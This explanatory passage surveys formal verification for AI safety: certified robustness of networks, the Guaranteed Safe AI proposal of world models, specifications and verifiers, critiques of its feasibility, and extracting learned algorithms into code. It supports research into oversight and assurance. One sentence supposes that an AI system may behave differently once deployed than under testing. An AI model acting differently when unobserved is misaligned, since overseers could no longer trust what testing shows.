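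They say that time and GPU memory limit the size of the models that bound propagation can certify, but LipNeXt avoids this limit because certifying takes no more memory than predicting. They also describe Lipschitz methods as up to ten times faster than smoothing. The difference is far larger for certification alone, because smoothing needs 10,000 or more passes and a Lipschitz network of the same size needs only one.

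In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees about a much broader property, an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach needs a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence in a highly capable system, because testers can miss a failure and the system may behave differently once deployed.

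They do not estimate how much compute this would take. They acknowledge that building and checking world models derived from physics would be immensely complex, and suggest combining simpler approximate models. They also expect each new system to take far fewer resources to check over time, since developers could reuse specifications and verification methods.

Experience with certified networks only partly supports that expectation. Researchers reuse verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, but they must run them again for each new network, which can take days of GPU time.

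However, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier to check a system's output instead of the system itself. If a language model translates a program from C to Rust and supplies a proof that the two versions are equivalent, the proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. Its running time depends on the length of the proof, not the size of the model, so the model could have a trillion parameters or more. This works only for tasks where someone can formally specify a correct output.

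Specifying safe behaviour in the physical world is much harder. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack sufficiently accurate data about the starting conditions. In a reply under the article, an advocate of provably safe AI agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusion, arguing that people are likely to face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and that AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics.

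Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about accuracy by including the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%, so long-running systems would need extremely accurate models or frequent new checks.

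Another proposal is to replace parts of a network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method extracted the algorithm a small network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it in Python, leading to a proof that the code works for all numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such extraction as a research direction but notes that it may capture only part of what a system has learned. For example, a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one their brain uses to recognise their mother. Image recognition, the task of most certified networks, may be among the hardest abilities to convert into code.

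The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but considers it uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. He also thinks that some proposals for biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, along with quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. No amount of spending on GPUs would make up for that missing science. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrower projects that do not depend on it, such as a login system that provably rejects anyone without the right credentials.
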